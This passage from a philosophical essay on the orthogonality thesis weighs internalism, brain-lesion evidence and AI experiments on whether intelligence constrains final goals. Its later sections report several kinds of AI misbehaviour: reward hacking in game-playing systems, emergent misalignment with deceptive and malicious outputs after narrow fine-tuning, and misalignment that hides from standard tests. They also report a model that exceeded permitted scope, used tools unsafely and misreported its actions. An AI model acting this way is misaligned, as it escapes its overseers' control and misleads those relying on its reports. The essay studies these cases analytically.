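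Boyd and Brink accept this. Brink thinks there could be an *amoralist*, a person who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. Boyd says that people learn about one another's good partly through sympathy, so someone without sympathy would probably be worse at moral reasoning too, but he treats this as a fact about human psychology. *Moral Judgment and Volitional Incapacity* (Kauppinen 2010) describes the general position, *externalism*, as the view that people tend to do what they believe is right because of human nature, not because of the nature of moral judgement. So even if goodness is necessarily identical with a natural property, it would motivate only contingently, and a paperclip maximiser could be an expert on goodness without being motivated by it.

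### Judgements that motivate by their nature

The defender needs internalism for the second step. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) surveys the many forms of it. In the simplest form, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. Depressed or exhausted people seem to be counterexamples, since they can judge that they ought to help a friend and feel no inclination to. Most internalists have therefore adopted weaker claims. The last column of the table applies each claim to a machine.

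| Form of internalism | When a moral judgement must motivate | How a machine could judge that it ought to spare people and still not care |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Always | It couldn't |
| Conditional on normality | When the judge is psychologically normal | Its psychology might not be normal |
| Conditional on rationality | When the judge is practically rational | It might plan perfectly without adjusting its aims to its beliefs about what it has reason to do |
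| Conditional on moral perception | When the judge really discerns the moral features of actions | It might lack that discernment |
| Deferred | When no suitably connected judgement, such as an earlier one of the judge's own or one made by her community, comes with motivation | It might have learned its moral language from people who do care |

Only simple internalism gives the argument its second step without further assumptions. Defenders of the rational version could add that a superintelligence would be practically rational, but that requires more than intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Even the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could be intelligent in that sense.

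Internalists have two main arguments for some necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. The first is that it is hard to believe a community makes moral judgements if its members classify actions as "right" and "wrong" much as we do but have never been moved by the classification. The second is Michael Smith's argument that externalists misdescribe good people. He argues that if moral judgements don't motivate by themselves, a good person must have a general desire to do whatever is right, and must care about her friends' welfare only because caring for them is right, which he calls a fetish. Externalists have disputed both arguments, and ordinary intuitions don't clearly favour internalism. When Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, most said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements despite lacking the motivation to meet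 them.

Internalism may also be true for a reason that doesn't help the argument. Jon Tresan compares moral judgements to planets. Necessarily, every planet orbits a star, but only because we don't call something a planet unless it does. Similarly, Tresan thinks a belief might count as *moral* only if motivation accompanies it, in the believer or in her community, although the belief itself, like any other, doesn't motivate. On this view, a machine could have a belief with the same content as our belief that killing is wrong and be entirely indifferent to it. If its community lacked the motivation too, we just couldn't call the belief "moral".

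On a simple version of Jamie Dreier's view, "good" refers, roughly, to whatever property the speaker likes actions to have. A paperclip maximiser that used the word this way would correctly judge that making paperclips was good, and would be motivated to make them. So internalism would hold without excluding any goal.

### Internalism as a discovery

Most philosophers have treated internalism as something that reflection could establish. But since their intuitions about amoralists conflict, some have turned to empirical evidence. Jesse Prinz draws on research into moral development, psychopathy and the influence of emotions on moral judgement. He argues that moral judgements *are* dispositions to have certain emotions, and therefore motivate. Björklund and colleagues point out that this kind of internalism is compatible with our being able to conceive of amoralists. We would expect this if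 moral judgement were connected to motivation in the way that water is connected to hydrogen.

Prinz's evidence concerns human beings, so it doesn't establish a necessity on its own. Kripke's schema also requires the defender to know a priori that if human moral judgements consist in emotional dispositions, then necessarily all moral judgements do. Someone who treats "moral judgement" as a natural kind term might accept that. But then a machine that believed without emotion that killing was wrong would have only a functional duplicate of a moral judgement. The machine could still predict which actions people would condemn, explain why, and win moral arguments.

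### Patients who seem to know and not care

Evidence can count against internalism more easily than for it. One person who makes a moral judgement and is not moved by it at all would refute the simple form, which holds that such a person is impossible. Any number of people who are moved by their moral judgements would still not show that everyone must be.

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, claims to have found such people. She argues that internalism is either too weak to be interesting or a substantive claim that the evidence shows to be false. Her evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial (VM) prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

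The patient known as EVR was a successful professional with a happy marriage and two children until 1975, when surgeons had to remove tissue from this region on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he was still highly intelligent and could still say what people ought to do in moral and social situations. But he couldn't hold down a job or plan effectively, and he divorced twice, the second time after six months of marriage.

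Researchers also measured how well the skin of patients like EVR conducts electricity. Arousal slightly increases this conductance, and emotionally charged pictures normally have this effect. Greene and Haidt (2002), in *How (and where) does moral judgment work?*, note that these patients respond abnormally. They also report an explanation from the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, according to which patients with this damage can't properly use "somatic markers", representations of bodily states that guide decisions by giving the available options emotional significance.

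In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) thinks that people need the ventromedial (VM) cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. This would explain why people with early damage fail to learn moral concepts, while people damaged as adults still answer moral questions as others do. She compares patients with VM damage to patients with hippocampal damage, who can't form new memories but can recall old ones. On her account, the VM cortex normally connects moral thinking to the systems for emotion and motivation, and damage to it cuts the connection. If a lesion can separate moral belief from motivation, the two are only contingently connected.

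Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine deny that the patients refute internalism. According to Björklund and colleagues, Kennett and Fine question both whether the patients have moral beliefs and whether they lack moral motivation. They also discuss psychopaths, whose apparent moral judgements they find too erratic and inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. In a later rejoinder, *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, they maintain that neither Roskies's data nor the other findings they consider undermine internalism.

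Roskies has a good case that the patients do hold moral beliefs. Michael Cholbi suggests that they reason about morality hypothetically, without believing the premises. She replies that someone who accepts only "if it is wrong to enslave people, it is wrong to sell them" can't answer "Is it wrong to sell people?", and the patients can. Cholbi might say that they don't really believe their answers because they don't act as believers would. But if believing that something is wrong requires being motivated to avoid it, internalism is true by assumption, and no patient could count against it.

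But later experiments suggest that the patients' beliefs are less normal than Roskies supposed. In one, people with this damage judged failed attempts to harm others more leniently than healthy people did. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) also disputes Roskies's neuropsychological evidence.

The evidence that these patients lack motivation is weaker still. An abnormal skin response to a picture shows that something is missing from a patient's emotional reaction, but a person can be motivated to keep a promise without a normal skin response. Bad behaviour doesn't show a complete lack of moral motivation either, since other motives might have been stronger. To refute simple internalism, Roskies needs a patient whose moral judgement produces no motivation at all, and these findings don't establish that such a patient exists.

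The patients are also poor examples of intelligence without morality. EVR planned badly for himself as well as for others, so the damage seems to have impaired part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. A defender of a link could take this to suggest that effective planning depends on the same mechanisms as moral motivation. But Damasio's hypothesis implies only that human planners need to feel that one option is better than another. It doesn't imply that the feeling must favour *morally* better options, and a planner that assigned a numerical value to each option might not need feelings.

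### Bostrom's three ways out

Even if moral beliefs can motivate without any prior desire, and the Humean theory of motivation is therefore false, Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could still be true. A highly intelligent agent could have desires that override the motivation from its moral beliefs, it could lack those beliefs, or its mind could be too alien to have beliefs and desires.

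Simple internalism holds only that a moral judgement will motivate "at least somewhat", so a machine might care a little about human life and enormously about paperclips. The stronger desire would override the weaker, and the machine would still be dangerous because it would behave much like a pure paperclip maximiser. But if every superintelligence had to care at least a little about morality for its own sake, none could have paperclips as its *only* final goal. The thesis would then not quite hold, because a claim linking intelligence to final goals would be true.

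However, the motivation might not amount to a goal. Kauppinen imagines Michelle, a member of the wartime Resistance with a severe fear of going outdoors. She judges that it is her duty to deliver a message but can't bring herself even to intend to go. If a judgement can fail to produce an intention, further argument is needed to show that moral motivation leads to a settled final goal.

Bostrom develops the possibility of missing beliefs most fully. Even if there are objective moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be flawless at means-ends reasoning and still lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. This seems to be his strongest reply, because he grants his opponent nearly everything about morality and denies only that skill at prediction and planning brings moral comprehension with it.

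The appeal to alien minds is harder to assess because it depends on what beliefs are. On Dennett's interpretationist account, a superintelligence would probably have beliefs, however strange its internal workings. But it might have beliefs in Dennett's sense without having the kind of state that Bostrom's opponent thinks can motivate by itself.

### Dung on what the machine would be missing

Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if simple internalism is true. A simple internalist can grant that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. She would say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. She would have to say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips,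 which Dung says is "not comforting".

His point creates a dilemma for the argument. If moral knowledge includes being motivated, the second step holds, but the first step becomes the claim that sufficient intelligence brings moral motivation, which the argument was supposed to prove. If moral knowledge is the kind the professor has, a superintelligence would plausibly have it, but the second step is false.

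An opponent may answer that, on the internalist's view, the professor lacks some knowledge, and that a superintelligence would not have that gap because by definition it surpasses us in practically every field. Dung replies that the professor's judgements fail to be genuine because they lack a motivational role, not because he isn't clever enough. This reply is convincing for internalists like Tresan, but less convincing against philosophers such as John McDowell, who think that it takes perception to see what a situation morally requires, and that anyone who sees it clearly is motivated by it. They could say that the professor is missing a fact, but they would still have to show that anything able to predict and plan better than any human must also be able to see such facts.

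Dung describes internalism as a conceptual claim about when we may say that someone makes a moral judgement. His reply therefore doesn't directly address the a posteriori version, but it can be extended to it easily enough. If research showed that moral judgements are by nature emotional dispositions, a superintelligence without emotions would make no moral judgements, but it could use its other beliefs to make paperclips just as well.

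Müller and Cannon would object that humans sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones. Even someone raised with the goal of counting grains of sand could think about it and change their mind. But this shows only that some agents can revise their goals, not that every sufficiently intelligent agent must.

Dung still has to explain why people often revise their goals if a paperclip maximiser would not, and he offers two explanations. The first is that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. This is hard to accept, since it would make friendship and justice only means to eating and breathing. The second is that intelligence and goals might have separate sources in machines even if they don't in people, since in standard reinforcement learning the designer chooses the reward and training supplies the skill. Systems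 that learn to play video games sometimes find that they can collect points indefinitely by moving in circles, and they do this very skilfully even though it defeats the purpose of the game.

Designers can't use just any reward function. If rewards are too rare, for example, the system has nothing to learn from. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex, real-world problems from almost any reward, or only from certain kinds. If only certain kinds worked, the learning process would restrict a machine's final goals even if the machine never made a moral judgement.

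## What empirical findings could reveal a necessary link

Experiments could show whether only certain kinds of reward can train a capable system. But someone who wanted to conclude that intelligence and goals are necessarily linked, and not just linked in the systems people have tested, would need four things:

1. An association. Capable systems have goals of a certain kind, even when different people built them by different methods and from different data.
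2. A mechanism that explains the association.
3. Interventions. When researchers change the goals, the capability disappears, and nothing else they do brings it back.
4. A reason to think that the mechanism is what intelligence *is*, and not just one way of producing it.

This list comes from asking what evidence would fill the blanks in Kripke's schema. No author in the literature on the orthogonality thesis sets it out.

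The third requirement is needed because two things can share a cause without depending on each other. For example, many white cats with blue eyes are deaf, but dyeing a deaf cat's fur black would not restore its hearing. Similarly, one training method might produce both skill and kindness in a machine, and the skill might survive if someone removed the kindness. The fourth requirement is the a priori conditional in Kripke's schema, which, unlike the others, has to be established by argument because no experiment can establish it.

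### One exception against any number of confirmations

One confirmed case of a highly intelligent agent without a given goal would refute the claim that every such agent must have it, because whatever is actual is possible. Finding agents that do have the goal could not prove the claim, however many there were, because the next one might lack it. Even if every highly intelligent agent that ever existed had the goal, it might still have been possible for one to lack it.

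This asymmetry helps critics of a link less than it seems to. To confirm an exception, they have to show both that the agent is intelligent enough and that it really lacks the final goal. A defender can set the intelligence threshold above every existing system and raise it whenever someone finds an exception. The claim then becomes very hard to refute until somebody builds a superintelligence, and by then it could be dangerous to have relied on it.

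Conforming cases can still make a necessary link more probable, but often only slightly. Here is a toy calculation with invented numbers. Suppose researchers find that more capable language models show more concern for human welfare. If there is a necessary link, they were certain to find this, so the probability of the finding is 1. If there is no link, they might still find it, because the models all learned from much the same human writing. Say that the probability is then 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, the finding favours the link by a factor of

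1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

Someone who had given the link a 1 per cent chance should now give it a 1.1 per cent chance.

Testing more models of the same sort would hardly help. If shared data produced the association in the first fifty models, it will probably produce it in the next fifty too. Systems with nothing in common would be a better test. If they had only a 0.1 probability of showing the association without a link, finding it would multiply the odds of a link by 10, raising a probability of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

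Testing intelligent systems could not distinguish a metaphysically necessary link from a law of nature, even if the systems had nothing else in common. If our laws of nature guarantee that intelligent systems acquire a certain final goal, every intelligent system anyone could build will have that goal, just as it would if the link were metaphysically necessary. The association therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so observing it doesn't favor either one, however many systems researchers test.

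### Patients who reason well and choose badly

Some of the best-known evidence that intelligent behaviour depends on something like caring comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, such as Roskies's patients. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) reports that such patients make bad decisions even though their IQ, memory, language and attention remain normal. He suspects that their loss of emotion explains this.

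Standard tests didn't detect the problem. EVR, for example, scored perfectly on a card-sorting test that is sensitive to many other frontal injuries. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, therefore invented a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but penalties total $1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card pays $50, but penalties total $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Nobody tells the players about these schedules or when the game will end.

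The 44 healthy players tried every deck, often went back to the high-paying ones at first, and then moved to the decks that paid better in the long run. EVR and other patients with similar damage kept returning to the losing decks. EVR played three more times over the following months and never improved. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played about as well as the healthy group.

Damasio would explain this by the patients' lack of somatic markers. In healthy people, these markers narrow the options, sometimes without the person noticing, so that only a few need careful thought. Without them, a person has to compare all the options by logic alone, which is slow and prone to error.

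The main support for this came from measurements of skin conductance. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared 7 patients with 12 healthy players during the game. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) recounts that both groups reacted to wins and losses, but only the healthy players began to react before they picked a card, and they reacted more strongly before picking from a risky deck. In a later experiment, healthy players seemed to start making good choices before they could explain why. Three of the six patients worked out how the game worked but kept choosing badly.

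Other psychologists doubt that unconscious markers guide the healthy players. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open-ended questions in that experiment had missed much of what players knew. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire during the game that asked, for example, how much they expected to win or lose from each deck. Students who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that would justify their choice. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it.

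Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. *Emotion-based learning*, a review of the research, adds that a numerical questionnaire can miss knowledge that takes the form of a feeling. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both knowledge and skin conductance. Their players did well, but their skin responses before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a different game, whose payoffs change over time, and also did not find the predicted effect.

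According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the somatic marker hypothesis accepts that conscious knowledge matters and claims only that emotion comes first and contributes to it. Fernie and Tunney's results call that order into question. Dunn and colleagues had already complained that there was little evidence that bodily signals cause better play. So the patients' impairment is well established, but the mechanism proposed to explain it is not.

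Even if Damasio's mechanism is real, it doesn't favour any particular goal. He proposed that the markers helped the players win play money, an aim about as arbitrary as making paperclips.

The injury also did not clearly change what the patients ultimately wanted. After a heavy loss they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players do, and then went back to it. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad. They also considered that the patients could imagine the consequences but not hold them in mind for long enough. Either way, the patients seem to have kept the goal and lost some of the ability to pursue it. To support a link between intelligence and goals, researchers would need to remove the goal and find that the ability was lost too.

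### Preferences in larger and smaller models

Researchers can compare many more artificial minds than injured brains. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about the outcomes in both orders and counted how often each model chose each one. Then they looked for a set of utilities, numbers that represent how much the model values each outcome, that would best explain its choices. They used the formula

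P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y*, μ is the average utility of an outcome and σ² is how much that utility varies. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 0.5. If *x* is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is about 0.84.

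The larger models had firmer and more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, in which it preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' preferences did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, also had fewer cycles.

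This association between capability and a feature of preferences partly meets the first requirement. But coherence doesn't determine which goals a system has. A machine that ranked every outcome by the number of paperclips would have perfectly coherent preferences. The models' preferences weren't reliably benign either, since in some cases they valued themselves over humans. Part of the association may also reflect comprehension, because a model that barely understands two options will choose between them erratically whatever it values.

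It is also unclear how deep the preferences go. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, on mathematics and on a subjective task, predicting emojis. Each model answered every question five times under the same settings. Both were highly consistent in mathematics but gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the emoji questions. This shows that a capable model can be inconsistent about subjective matters, but predicting emojis is a poor test of values, because a person with firm moral convictions might also hesitate between two similar emojis.

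An association between capability and *good* values would be more relevant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. Its explanation is that the models learn from human writing, and people mostly write things that their readers will find morally acceptable. A model that has learned to predict such text will complete "Killing innocent people is …" with a condemnation. If that explanation is correct, shared training data predicts the association about as well as a necessary link would, as in the toy calculation. A model could also reason well about morality without having a moral final goal, as Dung's professor of ethics could.

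There is some direct evidence that a model's origins affect how it behaves. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examined how 12 factors, such as threats and conflicts between goals, influenced the behaviour of 23 language models. When the researchers randomly assigned models one of eight goals, the choice of goal had more similar effects on models from the same family than on models from different families. They found the results otherwise hard to interpret, but the similarity within families is a reason not to count several models from one company as independent tests.

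### Changing a model's values

Researchers can try to change a language model's final goals while leaving the rest of the model alone, which nobody can do with a person. For example, Mazeika and colleagues adjusted a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that were not part of the adjustment.

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues had a more surprising result. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models on a small set of examples that answered programming requests with insecure code the requests had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the models also began to behave badly in matters unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code with an explanation that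 it was for teaching. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then lowered the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method.

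Papers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changes the model only very slightly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), however, cites a replication that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes, and another study in which the rate stayed well under 1 per cent. It adds that the models trained on insecure code for teaching sometimes show the effect too. So narrow fine-tuning can change a model's conduct broadly, but it often doesn't.

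The emergent misalignment experiment links one kind of conduct to another. It suggests that a model's values are connected, which may encourage someone who believes in a link between intelligence and goals. To meet the third requirement, however, intelligence would have to be connected to those values too, so that a model with bad values became stupid. The misaligned models evidently kept some of their ability, because deceiving people takes skill.

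*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* has a better design for testing this. It compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, pairs each harmful set of training examples with a harmless one, and measures capability. If harmful training consistently made models less capable and harmless training did not, that would be the first real sign of a dependence. Researchers would still have to check that the harmful examples had not simply taught the models wrong facts, and try to restore the capability without restoring the values.

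*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that forcing a language model to maximise a single quantity, such as paperclips, would close off useful lines of thought and make the model less creative and less intelligent, even when it is making paperclips. This claim could be tested on systems that learned from human text. If it proved true, a defender of orthogonality could still answer that the training had damaged a mind built around many values, and that a mind built around one value from the start might do better.

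Nobody has settled why emergent misalignment happens. *Follow the Gradient* reports one explanation, that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning lead to much the same internal representation of general misalignment. On this account, becoming broadly misaligned is a more stable solution than misbehaving only on the narrow task, and fits the training examples better. If this is right, the explanation concerns what is easy for a model to learn, given what it already represents. Engineers may learn a good deal about language models from it, but it doesn't establish which combinations of values are possible.

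All these studies also share a measurement problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained first on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After 10,000 of these examples, one model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, it misbehaved substantially on 2 of the 8 questions. Anyone who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the bad values were gone.

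### A more capable model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was also more deceptive, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

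Capability appears to have risen here while conduct got worse. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions a similar pattern in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. If greater intelligence steadily improved a system's values, we would expect the more capable models to behave better.

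But the models all came from one company, and the change has an ordinary explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to make a model push through obstacles and also keep it within its permitted scope. A model that has learned to persist may well treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get past.

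A system's behavior in tests doesn't establish what its final goals are, either. A model might exceed its permissions because finishing the user's task is its final goal, because its final goal is whatever its training rewarded, or out of a habit of persisting that serves no final goal. So GPT-6.1 Astra isn't a confirmed exception to a claim linking intelligence to final goals, and passing all of OpenAI's tests wouldn't confirm that a model fits the claim. A defender can also say that GPT-6.1 Astra falls below the claim's intelligence threshold, since it isn't a superintelligence.

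### How minds arose and what minds must be

The table sets each body of evidence against the four requirements.

| Evidence | Association across independent systems | Mechanism | Changing the goals destroys the capability | Reason to think the mechanism is what intelligence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with frontal damage | No: they belong to one species, and their IQ survived a loss of emotion | Somatic markers, which are disputed | No: the injury impaired decisions without clearly changing the goal | None |
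| Preferences of language models | Partial: capability goes with coherence, but the models share training text | None established | No: researchers changed some preferences on purpose | None |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Not tested | Contested | Not shown: models that became deceptive kept enough skill to deceive | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No: a more capable model behaved worse | Possibly training for persistence | Not tested | None |
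| Evolution of organisms | Partial: many species, but all with a common ancestry | Natural selection | Not tested | An argument that intelligence needs values to judge what is relevant |

Only the last row has an entry in the final column. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen starts from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection has therefore given them internal mechanisms that select behavior in its place. For example, a berry's bitter taste makes an animal spit it out before the poison can kill it. More complex animals have many layers of such mechanisms, including fear, curiosity and attachment. Perception and reasoning evolved along with them to help the animal notice what mattered to its survival.

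Even if all of this is true of every intelligent organism on Earth, it doesn't establish what intelligence has to be. Until the nineteenth century, everything that flew under its own power had muscles and needed food. A biologist could have correctly explained how flight, muscle and hunger had evolved together, but that explanation would not have shown that an aeroplane was impossible.

Heylighen himself says that language models show remarkable intelligence but have no drive to maintain themselves, no goals of their own and no inherent values, only preferences acquired from people. If he is right on both points, intelligence doesn't require the kind of values that evolution gave to organisms.

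His other argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that any agent in a complicated world faces far more possibilities than it could examine. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. An agent must ignore nearly all the possibilities it faces, so it needs some sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks that values provide it. He concludes that a machine with one overriding goal would be overwhelmed. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for instance, it would have to consider an endless list of threats, including hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs.

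This comes closer to meeting the fourth requirement, because it concerns what any intelligent agent has to do, not just what organisms happen to be like. But what is relevant depends on the agent's goal. A paperclip maximiser needs to notice the price of wire but can ignore most poetry. Chess programs can't examine 4 × 10^88 sequences either, yet they beat the best human players. They estimate how promising a position is for winning and look further only where that seems worthwhile.

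Heylighen would reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas a factory owner has to deal with people, weather and other surprises. That is a good reason to think a paperclip maximiser would need many rules of thumb, perhaps including some that conflict. But it could use them all as means to making paperclips, so the reply doesn't show that it would need many *final* goals. To show that, Heylighen would have to show that no possible set of rules could pick out what is relevant unless the agent also cared about something besides paperclips for its own sake. Studies of organisms and language models can't establish this, because they cover only minds that evolved or that learned from minds that evolved.

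## Whether a necessary link would limit the machines that can be built

Suppose researchers found that intelligence is, by its nature, the working of some mechanism M, and that nothing running on M could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Then no superintelligence could be a pure paperclip maximiser. But this wouldn't rule out building a machine that plans better than humanity and whose only final goal is making paperclips.

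### A different mechanism for the same job

The *functional duplicate reply* goes like this:

1. "Intelligent" refers to M, so a system without M isn't intelligent, however well it plans.
2. Nothing running on M could have making paperclips as its only final goal.
3. Another mechanism, N, predicts and plans just as well as M and allows that goal.
4. So a machine running on N could outplan every human, pursue only paperclips, and do all the damage people feared from a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

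The first two lines are what the researchers discovered, and the third is consistent with them. We would learn from their discovery not to call the machine intelligent, but the discovery would not affect what the machine could do.

For comparison, every morphine molecule contains three oxygen atoms, and this is necessary if Kripke is right about chemical kinds. Knowing this does little to help a doctor prevent overdoses, because fentanyl, whose molecules contain only one oxygen atom, acts on the same receptors in the brain and is 50 to 100 times as strong.

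Bostrom similarly replaces "cognitive system" with the more neutral "optimization process" when he considers minds too alien to have beliefs and desires. He also warns that, in asking whether a system's behaviour is rational or justified, we should not overlook systems that fail those standards but are still very powerful.

### Agents and shmagents

Philosophers have argued over a similar reply in ethics. *Constitutivists* try to derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Someone who ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess, and constitutivists think that certain rational or moral standards likewise bind anyone who acts. Enoch (2006) objects to this strategy in *Agency, shmagency*. Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question* that Enoch grants the constitutivists their account of agency and then imagines a *shmagent*, a being that is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever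 feature the norms come from. The shmagent can agree that it isn't an agent and ask why it should be one.

In both cases, someone argues that everything in a category must have some feature, and the reply describes something outside the category that is otherwise much the same. But Enoch asks whether norms have authority over the shmagent, whereas the question about N is what a machine could do. Most constitutivist answers to Enoch therefore don't help a defender of the link.

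Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency is inescapable. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because only agents weigh reasons. So a shmagent who demands a reason to become an agent is already behaving as one. This may satisfy a sceptic, but a machine can make paperclips without demanding reasons. Ferrero himself calls agency "ontologically optional" and accepts that some things are utterly indifferent to it.

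Silverstein thinks that agency is easy to escape, for instance by falling asleep. Having to act in order to escape it doesn't make it inescapable, just as having to stand up in his office before he can leave doesn't make the office inescapable. He argues instead that it makes no sense to ask what reasons a shmagent has, because only beings capable of acting for reasons can have reasons. Squirrels, he says, do all sorts of things, but not for reasons. Even if he is right, a machine could strip a country of its iron without having reasons, just as a squirrel can empty a bird feeder.

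According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, the nature of intelligence could restrict the goals of everything intelligent even if machines that aren't intelligent can do the same work.

Silverstein also denies that a shmagent would be much like an agent. If a feature makes agency what it is, he argues, a being without it would at best resemble an animal driven by its desires. He compares Enoch's suggestion to a game called "shmess" that is like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. A defender of the link could say that if M is what enables intelligent systems to plan, a system without M couldn't plan. But M might enable some systems to plan while others plan by different means, just as most cars move by burning petrol while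 electric cars move without it.

*New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) describes shmagents who are hard to dismiss as mere animals. Its Martians act on ordinary beliefs and desires, but nothing in their psychology commits them to the moral principle that the constitutivist Christine Korsgaard considers essential to agency. Its Saturnians act on "besires", single mental states that both represent the world and motivate behavior. Neither group counts as agents on Korsgaard's theory, yet both are knowledgeable, deliberate about what to do and weigh considerations against each other.

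Leffler stipulates that these beings are intelligent, which is fair because he needs them only to show that a theory of agency leaves something out. But someone worried about real machines can't stipulate that N would work. The machine also has to be good at finding means to its ends. Leffler's *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024) extends his objection to norms of means-end reasoning, but a machine that ignored the means to its ends would plan badly, and so wouldn't be a functional duplicate.

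### If no other mechanism would work

A defender of the link should question whether N can exist. Describing N as something that does the same job in another way doesn't show that anything fits the description, as with van Inwagen's example of transparent iron. Perhaps M is the only mechanism that could plan at a superhuman level in our universe. AIXI, for example, works quite differently from a brain, but no computer can run it. Armstrong's argument from an ideal designer doesn't show that N can exist, because it assumes that the designer would succeed.

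By answering in this way, the defender changes her claim. She started with a claim about M:

- Necessarily, nothing running on M has making paperclips as its only final goal.

She now needs a claim about every mechanism:

- For every mechanism X, if our laws of nature allow X, and X predicts and plans better than any human, then nothing running on X has making paperclips as its only final goal.

The claim about M concerns the nature of intelligence, while the claim about every mechanism concerns all the physically possible ways of doing what intelligence does. The second claim could be true even if intelligence had no hidden nature. The first supports the second only if nothing but M can do what intelligence does.

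Testing machines can't do much to confirm the claim about every mechanism, because nobody can test designs that nobody has thought of. Physicists do sometimes prove things about every possible design, however. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that there is a limit to how much work any engine can get from heat. In modern terms, an engine working between a hot temperature T₁ and a cold temperature T₂, both in kelvin, can convert at most this fraction of the heat into work:

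1 − T₂/T₁

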